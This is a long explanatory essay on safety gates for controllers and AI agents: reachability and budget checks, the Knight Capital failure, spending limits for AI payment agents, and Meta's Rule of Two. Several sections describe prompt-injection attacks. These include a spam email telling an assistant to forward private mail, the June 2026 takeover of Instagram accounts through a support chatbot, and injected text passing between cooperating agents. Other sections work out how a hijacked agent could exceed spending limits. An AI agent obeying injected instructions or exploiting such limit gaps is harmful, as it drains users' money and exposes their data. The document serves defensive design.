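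In 2018, Dalal and colleagues proposed a widely cited "safety layer" for learned controllers. It used recorded data to learn how each command would change each safety measurement one step later, then made the smallest correction that kept the predicted measurements within their limits. One step is too little warning for a fast vehicle to stop. If the measurement is distance, the layer lets the vehicle drive at 20 m/s until it is about 12 m from the obstacle, because only then would the next step take it past the 10 m limit. The layer could prevent the crash if its designer replaced distance with the stopping margin, d − v²/2b, but the designer would then have already done the hard part by working out that margin.

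### Computing the safe action set

Few systems have a formula as simple as v²/2b. One general method is reachability analysis, which calculates a set containing every state an action could lead to, allowing for disturbances. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to use it. A designer can calculate in advance a set of states in which the system can always remain, and the gate then checks that every possible next state lies inside that set. The gate can instead predict several seconds ahead during operation and require the prediction to end in a safe state, such as a standstill. The safe ending is necessary because a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s with 30 m clear will not collide in the next second but can no longer stop in time.

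The calculated set is usually larger than the set of states the system could reach. The gate therefore refuses some safe actions, much as an inner box does, but it never allows an unsafe one as long as its model holds.

The calculation can also be very large. Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022) note in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* that Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a standard method, divides the state space into a grid, so the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 values per variable, the vehicle's speed and distance give 10,000 grid points. The flat drone with two rotors has two variables for position, two for velocity, one for tilt and one for rate of tilt, so its grid has a trillion points.

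A control barrier function replaces the grid with a formula for the safety margin, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The gate limits how fast the margin may shrink, usually in proportion to the margin left. For the vehicle, the margin h is d − v²/2b. At 15 m/s with 25 m clear, h is 2.5 m. If the margin may shrink by at most h per second, the vehicle must brake at 4.2 m/s² or harder. If the limit is 5h per second, braking at 0.8 m/s² is enough. Both rules are stricter than the exact calculation in the table, which lets the vehicle accelerate. Kochdumper and colleagues list this strictness as a drawback of barrier functions in general, and add that a suitable function is often hard to find, especially when obstacles move.

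Predictive control needs no such function. At each step, it searches for a sequence of commands that meets the constraints over the next few seconds, carries out the start of the sequence, and then plans again. According to Kochdumper and colleagues, the search usually cannot account directly for noise and measurement errors in nonlinear systems, so a plan that is safe when computed may be unsafe when carried out.

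All these methods are harder to apply when the safe action set is not convex. If a vehicle can pass an obstacle by steering hard left or hard right, the average of the two commands drives it into the obstacle. To find the closest safe command, a program must choose a side as well as an angle. Kochdumper and colleagues handle this with yes-or-no variables, which make the optimisation slower. Many designers instead allow only a convex part of the set, such as the commands that steer the vehicle left.

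### Learning behind such a gate

Markgraf and colleagues tested how well controllers learn when each action is projected onto the closest point in a safe set. These sets changed with the state, whereas earlier comparisons had mostly used fixed limits. The four simulated tasks were balancing a pendulum, steadying the flat drone, steering a point robot past three obstacles, and running a battery and heat pump in a building. The indoor temperature had to stay between 18 and 24 °C despite changes in the weather.

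Projection can be applied as part of the environment, the simple method that did well in the benchmark by Kasaura and colleagues, or inside the policy network. Both versions obey the same constraints, so the comparison concerns performance and computing time. The table gives average returns for one learning algorithm over seven training runs, and returns closer to zero are better. The columns with a penalty show the best result among several ways of penalising corrections.

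| Task | Environment | Policy | Environment with penalty | Policy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 | −13.2 | −7.5 |
| Drone | −49.4 | −66.3 | −42.8 | −44.3 |
| Point robot | −34.2 | −51.3 | −32.7 | −26.1 |
| Building | −16.1 | −26.5 | −18.7 | −12.6 |

Without a penalty, the environment version was clearly better on three of the four tasks, because the policy version loses gradient information whenever the gate corrects a command. With a penalty, the policy version matched or beat the environment version but took 3.6 to 12.5 times as long to train. Returns varied a lot between runs, by about 20 points on the point robot, so the smaller differences mean little. With a second algorithm, the two plain versions gave identical results, as Markgraf and colleagues had proved they would.

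The penalty also reduced how often the gate had to correct the controllers. On the drone, the plain environment version needed 194 corrections per episode, while the version with the strongest penalty needed 46 and earned a slightly higher return. In the building, stronger penalties eliminated corrections but lowered the return, probably because the controller stayed further from the limits than necessary.

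A gate can also slow learning by interfering with commands that make things safer. Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found this problem in ATACOM, an existing gate for robots. Near a limit, ATACOM weakened movements away from it as well as towards it, so a robot that came close had trouble leaving. Their new version calculates whether a proposed command would bring the robot closer to each limit, and ignores the limits the robot would move away from.

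Magliano and colleagues trained controllers on simulated air hockey, with a simple flat arm and a realistic industrial one, and on a drone following a target around an obstacle. Each experiment used 15 random seeds. The new version learned faster than the original on every task and generally ended with better performance. Violations stayed close to zero for both, though the new version allowed somewhat more early in training, when the robot moved more freely. In a variant that learns the constraints from data, the change helped when the flat arm's controller set velocities but had no clear effect when it set accelerations.

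### When the model is wrong

All these gates predict what an action will do, so an incorrect model can lead them to approve an action that causes a crash. If a wet road reduces the vehicle's braking to 3 m/s², a stop from 20 m/s takes 67 m. A gate whose model still uses 5 m/s² will let the vehicle get within about 40 m of an obstacle at full speed. Magliano and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes a perfect model. Even in simulation, faster movements of the industrial arm caused small violations because the gate's model left out the motor torques and the low-level controller.

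The usual reply is that a crude model is acceptable if its errors are on the safe side. Krasowski and colleagues require the model to be "conformant", meaning it covers every safety-relevant behaviour the real system can show. For example, an engineer could assume braking of 3 m/s² and a delay of half a second, which gives a stopping distance of about 77 m at 20 m/s. The guarantee then holds on wet roads, but on dry ones the vehicle slows down much earlier than it needs to.

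Kochdumper and colleagues suggest setting such bounds from measurements of the real system. This helps only if the measurements include the bad cases. On ice, with braking of 1 m/s², the stop takes 200 m, and no number of tests on wet asphalt would reveal that. Other road users are harder to bound, since almost any position becomes unsafe if another driver is determined to cause a collision. Designers therefore often guarantee only that the vehicle will not cause a collision itself. Krasowski and colleagues accept that where nobody has a conformant model, only methods without hard guarantees are available.

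This objection also applies to separate limits. Whoever chose 10 m as the minimum distance made an assumption about the brakes, but a gate with separate limits doesn't require them to state it.

### Budgets for a whole run

Other harms, such as those from heat, wear and radiation, accumulate with no single point of no return, and the total can be unacceptable even when each step is acceptable. The standard framework for these problems is the constrained Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward and a cost for each action, and a budget. The task is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost stays within the budget.

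A policy can satisfy a limit on expected cost and still exceed that limit in individual runs. If a policy has a cost of 0 in nine runs and 100 in the tenth, its average cost is 10, so it satisfies a budget of 10 while exceeding it tenfold in one run out of ten. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, found a similar problem with a simulated double pendulum. Controllers trained with a limit on average cost learned to favour the task from some starting positions and safety from others, so the average was within the limit but many runs were not. Sootla and colleagues argue that for aircraft landings and similar tasks, the limit should hold in every run (strictly, with probability 1).

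A per-step check can enforce such a limit if it is given the remaining budget. Suppose a robot inspects rooms along a radioactive corridor and may absorb at most 10 units of radiation per trip. It absorbs 1 unit each time it moves to a neighbouring room and 3 each time it inspects a room. If it goes to room 2, inspects it twice and returns, it absorbs 2 + 6 + 2 = 10 units. If it goes to room 3, inspects it once and returns, it absorbs 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, so both trips are safe. But if it goes to room 3, inspects it twice and returns, it absorbs 3 + 6 + 3 = 12, which is over the limit.

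No stateless check can separate these trips, because the second inspection of room 3 looks exactly like the first. Recording the remaining budget helps, but comparing it with the cost of the next action is not enough. After one inspection of room 3, the robot has 4 units left. A second inspection costs only 3, but it would leave 1 unit for an exit that costs 3. The gate should therefore allow an action only if

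cost of the action + cheapest way out afterwards ≤ remaining budget.

The second inspection of room 3 needs 3 + 3 = 6 units, so the gate blocks it. The second inspection of room 2 needs 3 + 2 = 5 units, exactly what the robot has left at that point, so the gate allows it.

This check is exact when costs and movements are predictable. If an action passes, the remaining budget covers the cheapest way out, so at least one action will pass at the next step, and the robot can always finish within budget. Conversely, every action in a trip that stays within budget passes, because the budget left at each step covers the rest of the trip, which costs at least as much as the cheapest way out. Brahmanage and Kumar prove the general version, in which later costs may count for less than earlier ones.

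The simpler check, which compares how much of the budget an action would use with how much remains, is sufficient when the agent can always stop without using more of the budget. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) makes this assumption and contrasts such budgets with collision avoidance, which depends on unpredictable future events. The objection about models is weaker for budgets because subtraction gives the exact remaining budget, provided the gate has accurate figures for how much each action uses.

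### What the extra state costs

A corridor with five rooms and a door has six positions. Adding a budget of 0 to 10 units gives 66 combinations, and a second budget with eleven levels, such as battery charge, raises the total to 726. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021), which tracks a damage budget in the same way, describes this growth in dimension as a seemingly big drawback.

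*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) proves that an action that is safe with one budget is also safe with any larger one. The gate therefore needs only one number for each position and action, the smallest budget that makes the action safe, rather than a separate entry for every budget. For inspecting room n, that number is n + 3.

The learner has a harder problem, because the most rewarding action may depend on the exact budget left. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, show that accounting for the budget need not require much more data. The variable added to track the budget changes in a known way, so their algorithm has to learn only how the original states change. Over T steps, both its lost reward and its total violation grow roughly as √T, which is about the best possible rate. But computation grows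 as T to the power 2.5 in a direct implementation, so ten times as many steps take over 300 times as much work. The constraint applies to long-run averages and allows some overspending along the way.

Sootla and colleagues designed a method to keep every run within a budget. It adds the remaining budget to what the controller observes and imposes a large penalty once the budget is used up. It works with standard learning algorithms because it changes only the environment. They trained each controller with five random seeds and tested most controllers on 100 runs per seed. On a pendulum task with a budget of 30, every run of the new method stayed within budget, while methods that limit the average amount used per run produced some runs that went over. On a more complex navigation task, a few runs of the new method also went over.

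Without the budget in its observations, the double-pendulum controller left much of its budget unused and did the task much worse, because it could not tell how much remained. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that the larger state may require more training data, and that their method does not prevent violations during training. The guarantee for every run also assumes an infinite penalty, which a program can only approximate.

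### Random and estimated costs

When the amount an action uses is random, a limit that must hold on every run is much stricter than a limit on the average. Suppose the corridor robot is in room 2 with 5 units left and is about to enter room 3, which uses 1 unit. Leaving room 3 usually uses 3 units, but one time in ten a door jams and leaving uses 8. The average exit uses 3.5 units, so the expected total is 4.5, and a limit on the average allows the move. But if the door jams, the robot has only 4 of the 8 units it needs to leave. A limit that must hold on every run has to count the exit as 8 units, so it forbids the move.

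Exact tracking fails here even under the expected-cost rule, because no action fits the remaining budget after a jam. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore adjust the recorded budget to account for chance. In this example, their method would set it to 8.5 after a jam and 3.5 otherwise. Weighted by probability, these values average 4, which is what the robot actually has left. So the expected total stays within the original budget, although single runs can exceed it.

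They tested the method on 38 benchmark tasks, training only on recorded data, with three budgets and three random seeds per task. Average cost was within budget on all 38. But on one task the average was 0.79 of the budget with a standard deviation of 2.10, so some runs must have gone far over budget.

They also trained a controller on about two years of ship movements in the Singapore Strait, with a penalty for coming within 555 m of another vessel. In the busiest traffic, the controller came that close in 26% of cases, compared with 30% for human captains, and reached its destination 88% of the time. A competing method cut these encounters to 11% but never reached the destination.

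Sometimes an action's use of the budget can be measured only afterwards, as when a language model agent starts a task of unknown length. *Green SARC* (2026) describes a gate that estimates this use, adds a safety margin based on past errors, and allows the action only if the total fits the budget. Each allowed action then exceeds the budget with probability at most δ, so the expected number of breaches among K allowed actions is at most Kδ. If δ is 1% and the gate allows 200 actions, the expected number is at most two. This bound assumes that new actions resemble those used to set the margin. An attacker who controls the agent could violate that assumption by choosing tasks that use more of the budget than the gate estimates.

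## Knight Capital in 2012 and spending limits for payment agents

A budget protects its owner only if the gate can stop the next action once the budget runs out. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, had a limit on the account where stray trades collected. On 1 August 2012, senior staff watched that account fill up while Knight's software kept placing orders.

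### What the order router did

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates brokers, investigated and issued a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

Knight's order router received a customer's order (the parent) and sent smaller child orders to the exchanges until the parent was filled. An old function in the router, Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped when the parent was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would send child orders without stopping if switched on.

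In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that would start on 1 August. The code reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the program started, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, and the eighth started Power Peg.

The faulty code processed 212 small customer orders. In about 45 minutes, it made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for over 397 million shares. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of 80 stocks it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of 74 others, and it lost more than $460 million on these positions. While looking for the cause, Knight's engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which started Power Peg there too.

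### Checks on single orders

The trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a limit on order size would have caught few of them. An order that bought 100 shares for a customer also looked the same as a duplicate of that order, so no stateless check could have told the two apart.

Knight checked individual orders. Several systems screened customers' orders before they reached the router, but these 212 orders were genuine. The router also had a price check, which stopped it from bidding more than 9.5% above the market's best offer or selling more than 9.5% below the best bid. The check did not cover these orders because they arrived before the market opened and were for the opening auction. Even if it had, according to the SEC, it would have missed erroneous orders in any stock whose price had moved by less than 9.5%.

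### The total that could not stop anything

Trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order went into the 33 Account, which had a limit of $2 million. Nothing connected this limit to the router. Knight's main monitoring tool displayed positions only after the trades had happened. It sent no alerts and did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy.

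By the end, the unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the account's $2 million limit. They grew by an average of $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at that limit would have triggered almost at once. The limit may have been too low for a hard stop, since the account also held positions from other sources. But even a firm-wide limit of $100 million would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds at the average rate, and Knight would have lost about $7 million if losses had grown in proportion to the positions.

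The software fault and the missing limit were separate failures. The SEC notes that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the fault. A limit on total exposure would not have prevented it, but would have stopped the resulting trading sooner, as it would for faults with other causes. Knight had already had such a fault in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk used leftover test data to generate live prices. Afterward, it fixed only that system. Knight could also have added automatic stops, since one of its trading groups already had them for some strategies.

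### What the Market Access Rule requires

In November 2010, the SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, to prevent this kind of accident. The rule requires brokers to block erroneous orders, including duplicates and orders that exceed suitable limits on price or size. Brokers must apply these limits to each order or over a short period.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) also requires controls that block any order that would take a customer's total exposure, or the broker's own, past a preset credit or capital threshold. Where appropriate, brokers must also set finer thresholds, for example by sector or security. When the SEC adopted the rule, it required brokers to have direct and exclusive control over these safeguards.

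Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

FINRA's *Market Access Controls*, 2017 guidance from the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, describes two ways brokers can limit their total exposure. They can give each account or system its own limit, chosen so that the limits add up to a reasonable total, or they can add up exposure across accounts and systems before each trade. Separate limits form an inner box, because any combination of exposures within them stays within the total. Adding up exposure is a joint rule, so every system has to report to the same place.

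The rule is still in force, and FINRA examines brokers for compliance. In its 2026 findings, FINRA's *Market Access Rule* criticises firms that rely too heavily on separate control systems and fail to consider their controls together.

### A law against splitting

Knight's router split orders by accident, but people also split transactions on purpose to stay under a limit. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 (Senate Banking Committee, 2025), so a customer who wants to avoid a report might deposit $9,000 on each of four days. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes it a crime to do this for the purpose of evading the report, with a penalty of up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. Nobody can tell the purpose from a single $9,000 deposit, so the law deters and punishes splitting but cannot block it in advance.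 The threshold was still $10,000 in July 2026, when lawmakers of both parties pressed for an increase (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). A bill in the U.S. Congress, the *STREAMLINE Act*, would raise it to $30,000, but people could still avoid reports by splitting their cash into deposits of $29,000.

### Limits on agents that pay

By 2026, several companies let AI agents spend money while the user is away. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for such payments. AP2 uses mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorised. The user signs an open mandate that sets conditions, and the agent then signs a closed mandate for each purchase. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the conditions a user can set, and verifiers outside the agent check them.

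Dakota's *Agentic Limits & Support Matrix* describes similar mandates for payments from crypto wallets to other wallets and bank accounts. Stripe's *Issuing spending controls* covers payment cards, which a business can issue to its agents. Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, sets limits on the wallets it provides for agents.

| Provider | Per payment | Per period or in total | Payees | Expiry |
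|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Minimum and maximum | Budget and number of payments, per mandate | Allowlist | Date on the mandate |
| Dakota | Maximum | Amount and number of payments per payee, by week, by month or for the mandate's lifetime | Up to 32, or any | Date on the mandate |
| Stripe | Maximum | Amount per card or per cardholder | Business categories and countries | Single-use cards available |
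| Circle | Maximum | Daily, weekly and monthly amounts | Lists for each blockchain | None listed |

AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, and it requires designers to treat every agent as a potential attacker. The important number is the most a hijacked agent can spend while passing every check.

### The worst total

Suppose a mandate allows $500 per payment and five payments a day. An agent that reaches both limits spends $2,500 a day, or $75,000 over a 30-day mandate. If the user signs a second mandate with the same terms and no limit covers the two combined, the agent can spend $5,000 a day and $150,000 in all.

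In general, the worst total is

mandates × payees × periods × cap per period,

where "payees" is 1 unless each payee has a separate cap. If the mandate sets no amount for the period, the cap per period is the largest payment times the number of payments.

| Limits | Worst total | Joint rule that closes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| $500 per payment and five payments a day, under each of two mandates | $5,000 a day | One daily total for the user |
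| $1,000 a month for each of 32 payees | $32,000 a month | One monthly total for all payees |
| $2,500 per calendar day | $5,000 within minutes, around midnight | A total for the past 24 hours |
| $200 mandate meant for one purchase, used ten times | $2,000 | A record that the mandate has been used |
| $100 per purchase and $1,000 a month, with totals 30 seconds out of date | $6,000 at two purchases a second | Subtracting the money before approving the purchase |

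The second row follows Dakota's design, which gives each payee a separate cap. If a user allows payments to any address, the mandate doesn't limit total spending, because an attacker can create new crypto addresses at will. Dakota extends an agent's authority only by adding new mandates, so a user has to add up all the live ones to know the agent's full authority.

If a spending limit resets on a schedule, an agent can spend the full amount just before the reset and again just after it. With a daily limit, it can spend all of Monday's allowance at 23:59 and all of Tuesday's two minutes later. Twice the limit is the most it can spend in any 24 hours, because that span touches at most two calendar days. Stripe's daily and monthly limits reset at midnight UTC, and Dakota's weekly limits reset at midnight UTC on Monday. A rolling limit prevents the doubling, but the gate must then store the time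 and amount of every recent payment instead of a single running total.

AP2 calls the reuse of a mandate double spending. One of its sample mandates allows up to $200 at a single shop and expires after an hour. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* forbids the agent's side to present such a mandate again unless a signed receipt confirms that the first attempt failed. Card networks and the other companies that verify mandates may refuse overlapping uses, but the protocol does not require them to. AP2 therefore suggests that ordinary code, separate from the language model, inspect each closed mandate before signing it. If that code fails and no verifier keeps a record, ten purchases of $200 can pass within the hour.

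An AP2 budget gives stronger protection because the verifier has to add each new payment to everything already spent under the mandate. FARIGATE, a small vendor's gate for AP2 payments, records the budget as evidence but does not yet enforce it. A FARIGATE user could sign a $1,000 budget and still depend on another company to track the total spent.

### Where the counter must sit

A counter can protect a budget only if it counts every payment from that budget and groups payments by whose money is at risk. AP2 keeps a separate counter for each mandate, so two mandates with $1,000 budgets allow $2,000 in total. Stripe can count spending across all of a cardholder's cards. If a company gives ten agents one card each, with a limit of $500 a day per card, the agents can spend $5,000 a day in total. If the cards share a cardholder, a daily limit of $2,500 on that cardholder halves the total, and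 any one agent can still spend up to $500 if the others leave enough.

Documentation does not always make clear which spending counts toward a limit. Circle describes a global limit that applies on every supported Ethereum-type blockchain, but does not specify whether spending on one blockchain reduces the allowance on the others. If it does not, a limit of $1,000 a month allows $5,000 a month across five blockchains. Units can also be unclear, as in AP2, which defines payment amounts in whole cents but gives a sample budget of 1000.00 without defining its unit. A gate that treated this budget as cents would stop the agent at $10.

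Payments can also bypass the counter. On many blockchains, a wallet owner can approve another party to withdraw up to a set amount later. Circle counts the full amount of an approval when the agent submits it, which is cautious because the other party may never withdraw all of it. But Circle's limits do not cancel existing approvals, and the other party can use them outside Circle without any check.

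If an agent has a Stripe card, a Circle wallet and a Dakota mandate, no single provider sees its total spending. The user could run a shared ledger, but each provider would have to check it before paying. It is simpler to fund all three from one prepaid account that holds only $2,500 and cannot be overdrawn. The balance then limits their combined spending, though the user has to top it up and the agent can still lose everything in it.

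A cap on total spending limits the size of a loss but does not ensure that each payment is correct. A hijacked agent can still send $400 to a thief without exceeding any limit, and preventing that requires a rule about where the payee's details came from.

### Requests that arrive together

Suppose a budget has $500 left and two requests for $300 each arrive at the same moment. The gate reads a balance of $500 for both requests and approves both, so the agent spends $600. To prevent this, the gate must check the balance and subtract the payment in one step that no other request can interrupt. It then reads a balance of $200 for the second request and rejects it.

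Stripe adds up spending on a best-effort basis, with a delay of up to 30 seconds. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* gives a sample card with limits of $100 per purchase and $1,000 a month. If the total were 30 seconds behind and no other check intervened, an agent making two $100 purchases a second could get 60 of them approved, worth $6,000, before the first one counted toward the monthly limit.

A business can close this gap by keeping its own ledger, because Stripe can ask it to approve each purchase in real time. By default, if the business doesn't answer within two seconds, Stripe applies the card's own rules. If a flood of requests slows the ledger beyond two seconds, purchases that fit those rules can go through without being checked against the shared count. The card's own limits therefore need to be tight enough to be safe without the ledger.

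Processing requests one at a time limits speed. If each update takes 5 milliseconds, one ledger can handle 200 payments a second. Knight's router averaged about 1,500 trades a second, so a ledger checking each one would have had less than 0.7 milliseconds per trade. The delay is negligible for a household or small company whose agents buy a few things an hour.

A large payment company could avoid the queue by dividing each budget among several servers. With $1,000 split equally among four, each server can approve up to $250 without consulting the others. This is the first of FINRA's two methods, and, as inner boxes usually do, it blocks some spending that the full budget would allow. No server can approve a $300 purchase, even if the user has spent nothing.

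The ledger also has to account for charges that change after authorisation. In an example from Stripe, a business authorises a $75 charge and the shop later collects $92. If the purchase used up the last $75 of a $500 budget, total spending becomes $517. The gate can set aside a margin for each purchase and release it when the final amount arrives, usually within a day or two. Until then, the agent cannot spend that money on anything else.

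### Legitimate bursts

A joint limit also blocks some legitimate spending. Suppose a company's agent usually spends $800 a day, and the company caps the daily total at $2,500. Before a trade fair, the agent needs to place seven orders of $400. The first six come to $2,400, so the gate blocks the seventh. A limit of five payments a day would have blocked the sixth as well. Raising the cap on the daily total to $5,000 would let all seven through, but would also double what a hijacked agent could spend on an ordinary day.

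The company could instead raise the limit for one day. Brokers do this too, and FINRA criticises those that change thresholds during the day without prior approval or fail to make sure that temporary increases end. Someone other than the agent has to approve an increase to its limit. Coinbase's agent wallet has spending caps for each call and each session, which only the user can set. But if nothing limits the number of sessions, an agent can spend ten times the session cap over ten sessions.

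Stripe can give an agent permission to create cards and cardholders. A new card with no limits of its own has a default limit of $500 a day, so an agent that created 20 such cards could spend $10,000 a day. A limit on the existing cardholder would not prevent this if the agent put the new cards under new cardholders. The company would have to withhold that permission from any agent that spends, or set a limit on the account that funds all the cards.

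## Meta's Rule of Two: three capabilities that are dangerous together

Spending limits cap the money a hijacked agent can lose, but they do not stop it from leaking a file or handing someone's account to a stranger. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), guidance for developers from the owner of Facebook and Instagram, limits which capabilities an agent may combine. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these three properties within a session:

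- Input: it can process untrusted text, such as web pages or email from strangers.
- Access: it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- Action: it can change state (alter something that lasts, such as a file or an account) or communicate externally.

Meta's main example is an email assistant with all three capabilities. An attacker sends it a spam email with a hidden instruction to collect the user's private mail and forward it. Removing any one capability stops the attack. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work in a test environment without real data, or send mail only to trusted recipients or after the user has checked the draft.

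If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta requires supervision, through human approval or another reliable check. Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning without reading it. An agent may also switch from one pair of properties to another during a session if the switch blocks the attack. For example, it could browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. It must not regain that ability later in the session, because its context still contains everything it has read.

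### Where the rule came from

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warned against combining private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can trick an agent with all three into sending private data out. A single tool can provide all three. GitHub's official connector let agents read private code, read public issues, which anyone can write, and publish changes that others could see. An allowlist containing only that connector would therefore still permit the dangerous combination.

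The trifecta covers only data theft. Meta widened "private data" to include sensitive systems, and "communicate externally" to include changing state.

Meta also drew on Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, a rule for human programmers from the project behind the Chrome browser. The rule dates from 2019, as Willison noted in *Chromium Docs* (2025). It lists untrustworthy inputs, high privilege, and a language such as C++ that does not protect memory from common bugs. Chrome's security team generally refuses new code with all three. A reviewer can see at once which language a program uses, but deciding whether an agent's input is trusted or its data sensitive takes more judgement.

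### Seven of eight combinations

Three yes-or-no properties give eight kinds of agent, and the Rule of Two allows seven of them. Meta describes one agent for each pair of properties:

- A travel assistant has input and access. It searches the web and knows the customer's private details, but a person confirms every booking.
- A research assistant has input and action. It fills in forms on any website, but in an isolated browser without the user's logins.
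- A coding agent has access and action. It changes the company's live systems, but reads only material from trusted authors.

These agents fail the swap test. If the travel assistant takes on the coding agent's value for action, it has all three properties, so no set of separate limits on each property can permit exactly the allowed agents.

A separate limit on a yes-or-no property can only allow it or ban it. If all three properties are allowed, the box holds all eight kinds of agent, including the dangerous one. To exclude that one, a company has to ban at least one property. Each ban halves the box, so the largest box that excludes the dangerous kind holds four of the seven safe kinds. Even this count overstates what the company keeps, because one of the four has none of the properties. A company that banned action for all its agents could keep the travel assistant but would lose the other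 two.

Bans on pairs of properties come closer to the Rule of Two, but each ban applies whatever the third property is. A ban on combining access with action stops the agent with all three properties, and also the coding agent, which reads nothing untrusted.

| Rule | Safe kinds of agent it allows, out of seven | Pairs it allows, out of three |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of Two | 7 | 3 |
| Ban on one pair | 6 | 2 |
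| Ban on one property | 4 | 1 |
| Ban on all three pairs | 4 | 0 |

Three boxes together reproduce the Rule of Two exactly, one for agents without input, one for agents without access and one for agents without action. Two boxes would not be enough, because any box that contains two of the allowed pairs also contains the agent with all three properties. In practice, a developer chooses one of the three boxes for each session and has to consider the properties together only at that point, because a gate can then enforce the box with ordinary per-dimension limits.

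Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, bans pairs of capabilities to prevent the trifecta. In the paper's policy for a fictional software company, an agent that can read the database may not also send external email or make web requests. If a task seems to need both, the gate removes the external permission. Noyan acknowledges that this would disrupt legitimate work, since companies often combine database reads with requests to their own internal servers. A gate that distinguished internal addresses from public ones would avoid that problem. Noyan has published the design and 600 sample tasks, but has not yet measured how often the bans would disrupt legitimate work.

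The ban on combining database reads with web requests is consistent with the Rule of Two. A request to a public website can bring in a stranger's text and send data out, so it gives an agent both input and action, and database reads add access, the third capability. The ban on combining database reads with external email goes further than the Rule of Two. It would stop an agent that looks up overdue invoices and emails the customers, even if that agent never read anything from a stranger. This makes sense if the company cannot tell which text is trustworthy, because it then has to assume that every agent has untrusted input. Under that assumption, the Rule of Two also bans combining access with action.

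### Harm without private data

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed Meta's rule because it covered more than data theft. He soon objected, however, that Meta's diagram labelled each pair of properties "safe", even though an agent that reads untrusted input and can change state may do harm without access to private data. He thought an exception for this pair would undermine the rule's simplicity.

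Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that access covers any sensitive system, not only private ones. An agent without this access can still write and communicate, but only with systems where it cannot seriously harm its user, such as a sandbox. Meta also relabelled the pairs from "safe" to "lower risk".

The reply answers the objection, but it means that the three properties are not independent. An agent that can change something important already has two of them, access to sensitive systems and the ability to act, so untrusted input gives it all three. For these agents, the Rule of Two effectively bans combining untrusted input with important actions. The rule therefore already includes the exception Willison had in mind, but a developer has to find it in the definition of "sensitive".

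In June 2026, hackers took over prominent Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support chatbot to link the accounts to a new email address (Willison, 2026). The chatbot read messages from strangers and could change accounts, and the hackers did not need it to reveal anything private. A developer who took access to mean only access to private data might have counted two properties and let the chatbot run unsupervised. Under Ayzenberg's definition, account recovery is a sensitive system, so the chatbot had all three properties and needed supervision.

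*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026), which models such attacks mathematically, treats untrusted input as enough reason to withdraw a dangerous power. In one example, the gate removes an agent's ability to pay as soon as it reads untrusted content. In another, an agent's choice of which image to fetch depends on secret data, so its requests can leak the secret. Withdrawing the ability to fetch images at the first untrusted read prevents this leak, while an allowlist of web domains does not.

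### A team of agents that each keep the rule

A developer could try to satisfy the Rule of Two by dividing a job among several agents, each with at most two properties. Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, shows that this can fail if the agents pass text to one another, because an instruction hidden in an email can travel from the agent that reads it to one that can act on it.

Alhindi built a team of five agents to pay a small firm's bills. The user sends requests to a coordinator, which passes work to the others. The table lists what each agent can access or do.

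| Agent | Untrusted input | Private data | Actions | Keeps the rule alone | Keeps it in the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Inbox | None | None | Yes | Yes |
| Invoice | None | Orders and receipts | Writes to a shared ledger | Yes | No |
| Coordinator | None | Bank status | Changes suppliers' bank details, stops agents, writes to the ledger | Yes | No |
| Approval | None | Orders and receipts | Approves payments, writes to the ledger | Yes | No |
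| Payment | None | Bank status | Makes payments, writes to the ledger | Yes | No |

The last column comes from a check that Alhindi runs before the team starts:

1. List the functions each agent can call, and mark those that return untrusted text, return private data or take an action.
2. Draw an arrow from one agent to another if the first can pass text to the second, either directly or by writing to a tool that the second reads.
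3. Follow the arrows from every agent that reads untrusted text, and record every agent the text can reach. Do the same for private data.
4. Reject the team if untrusted text and private data can both reach an agent that can take an action.

In this team, the email agent passes text to the invoice agent, which passes text to the coordinator. The invoice agent also writes notes in the ledger, where the approval and payment agents can read them. Untrusted text can therefore reach all four agents that have private data and can act.

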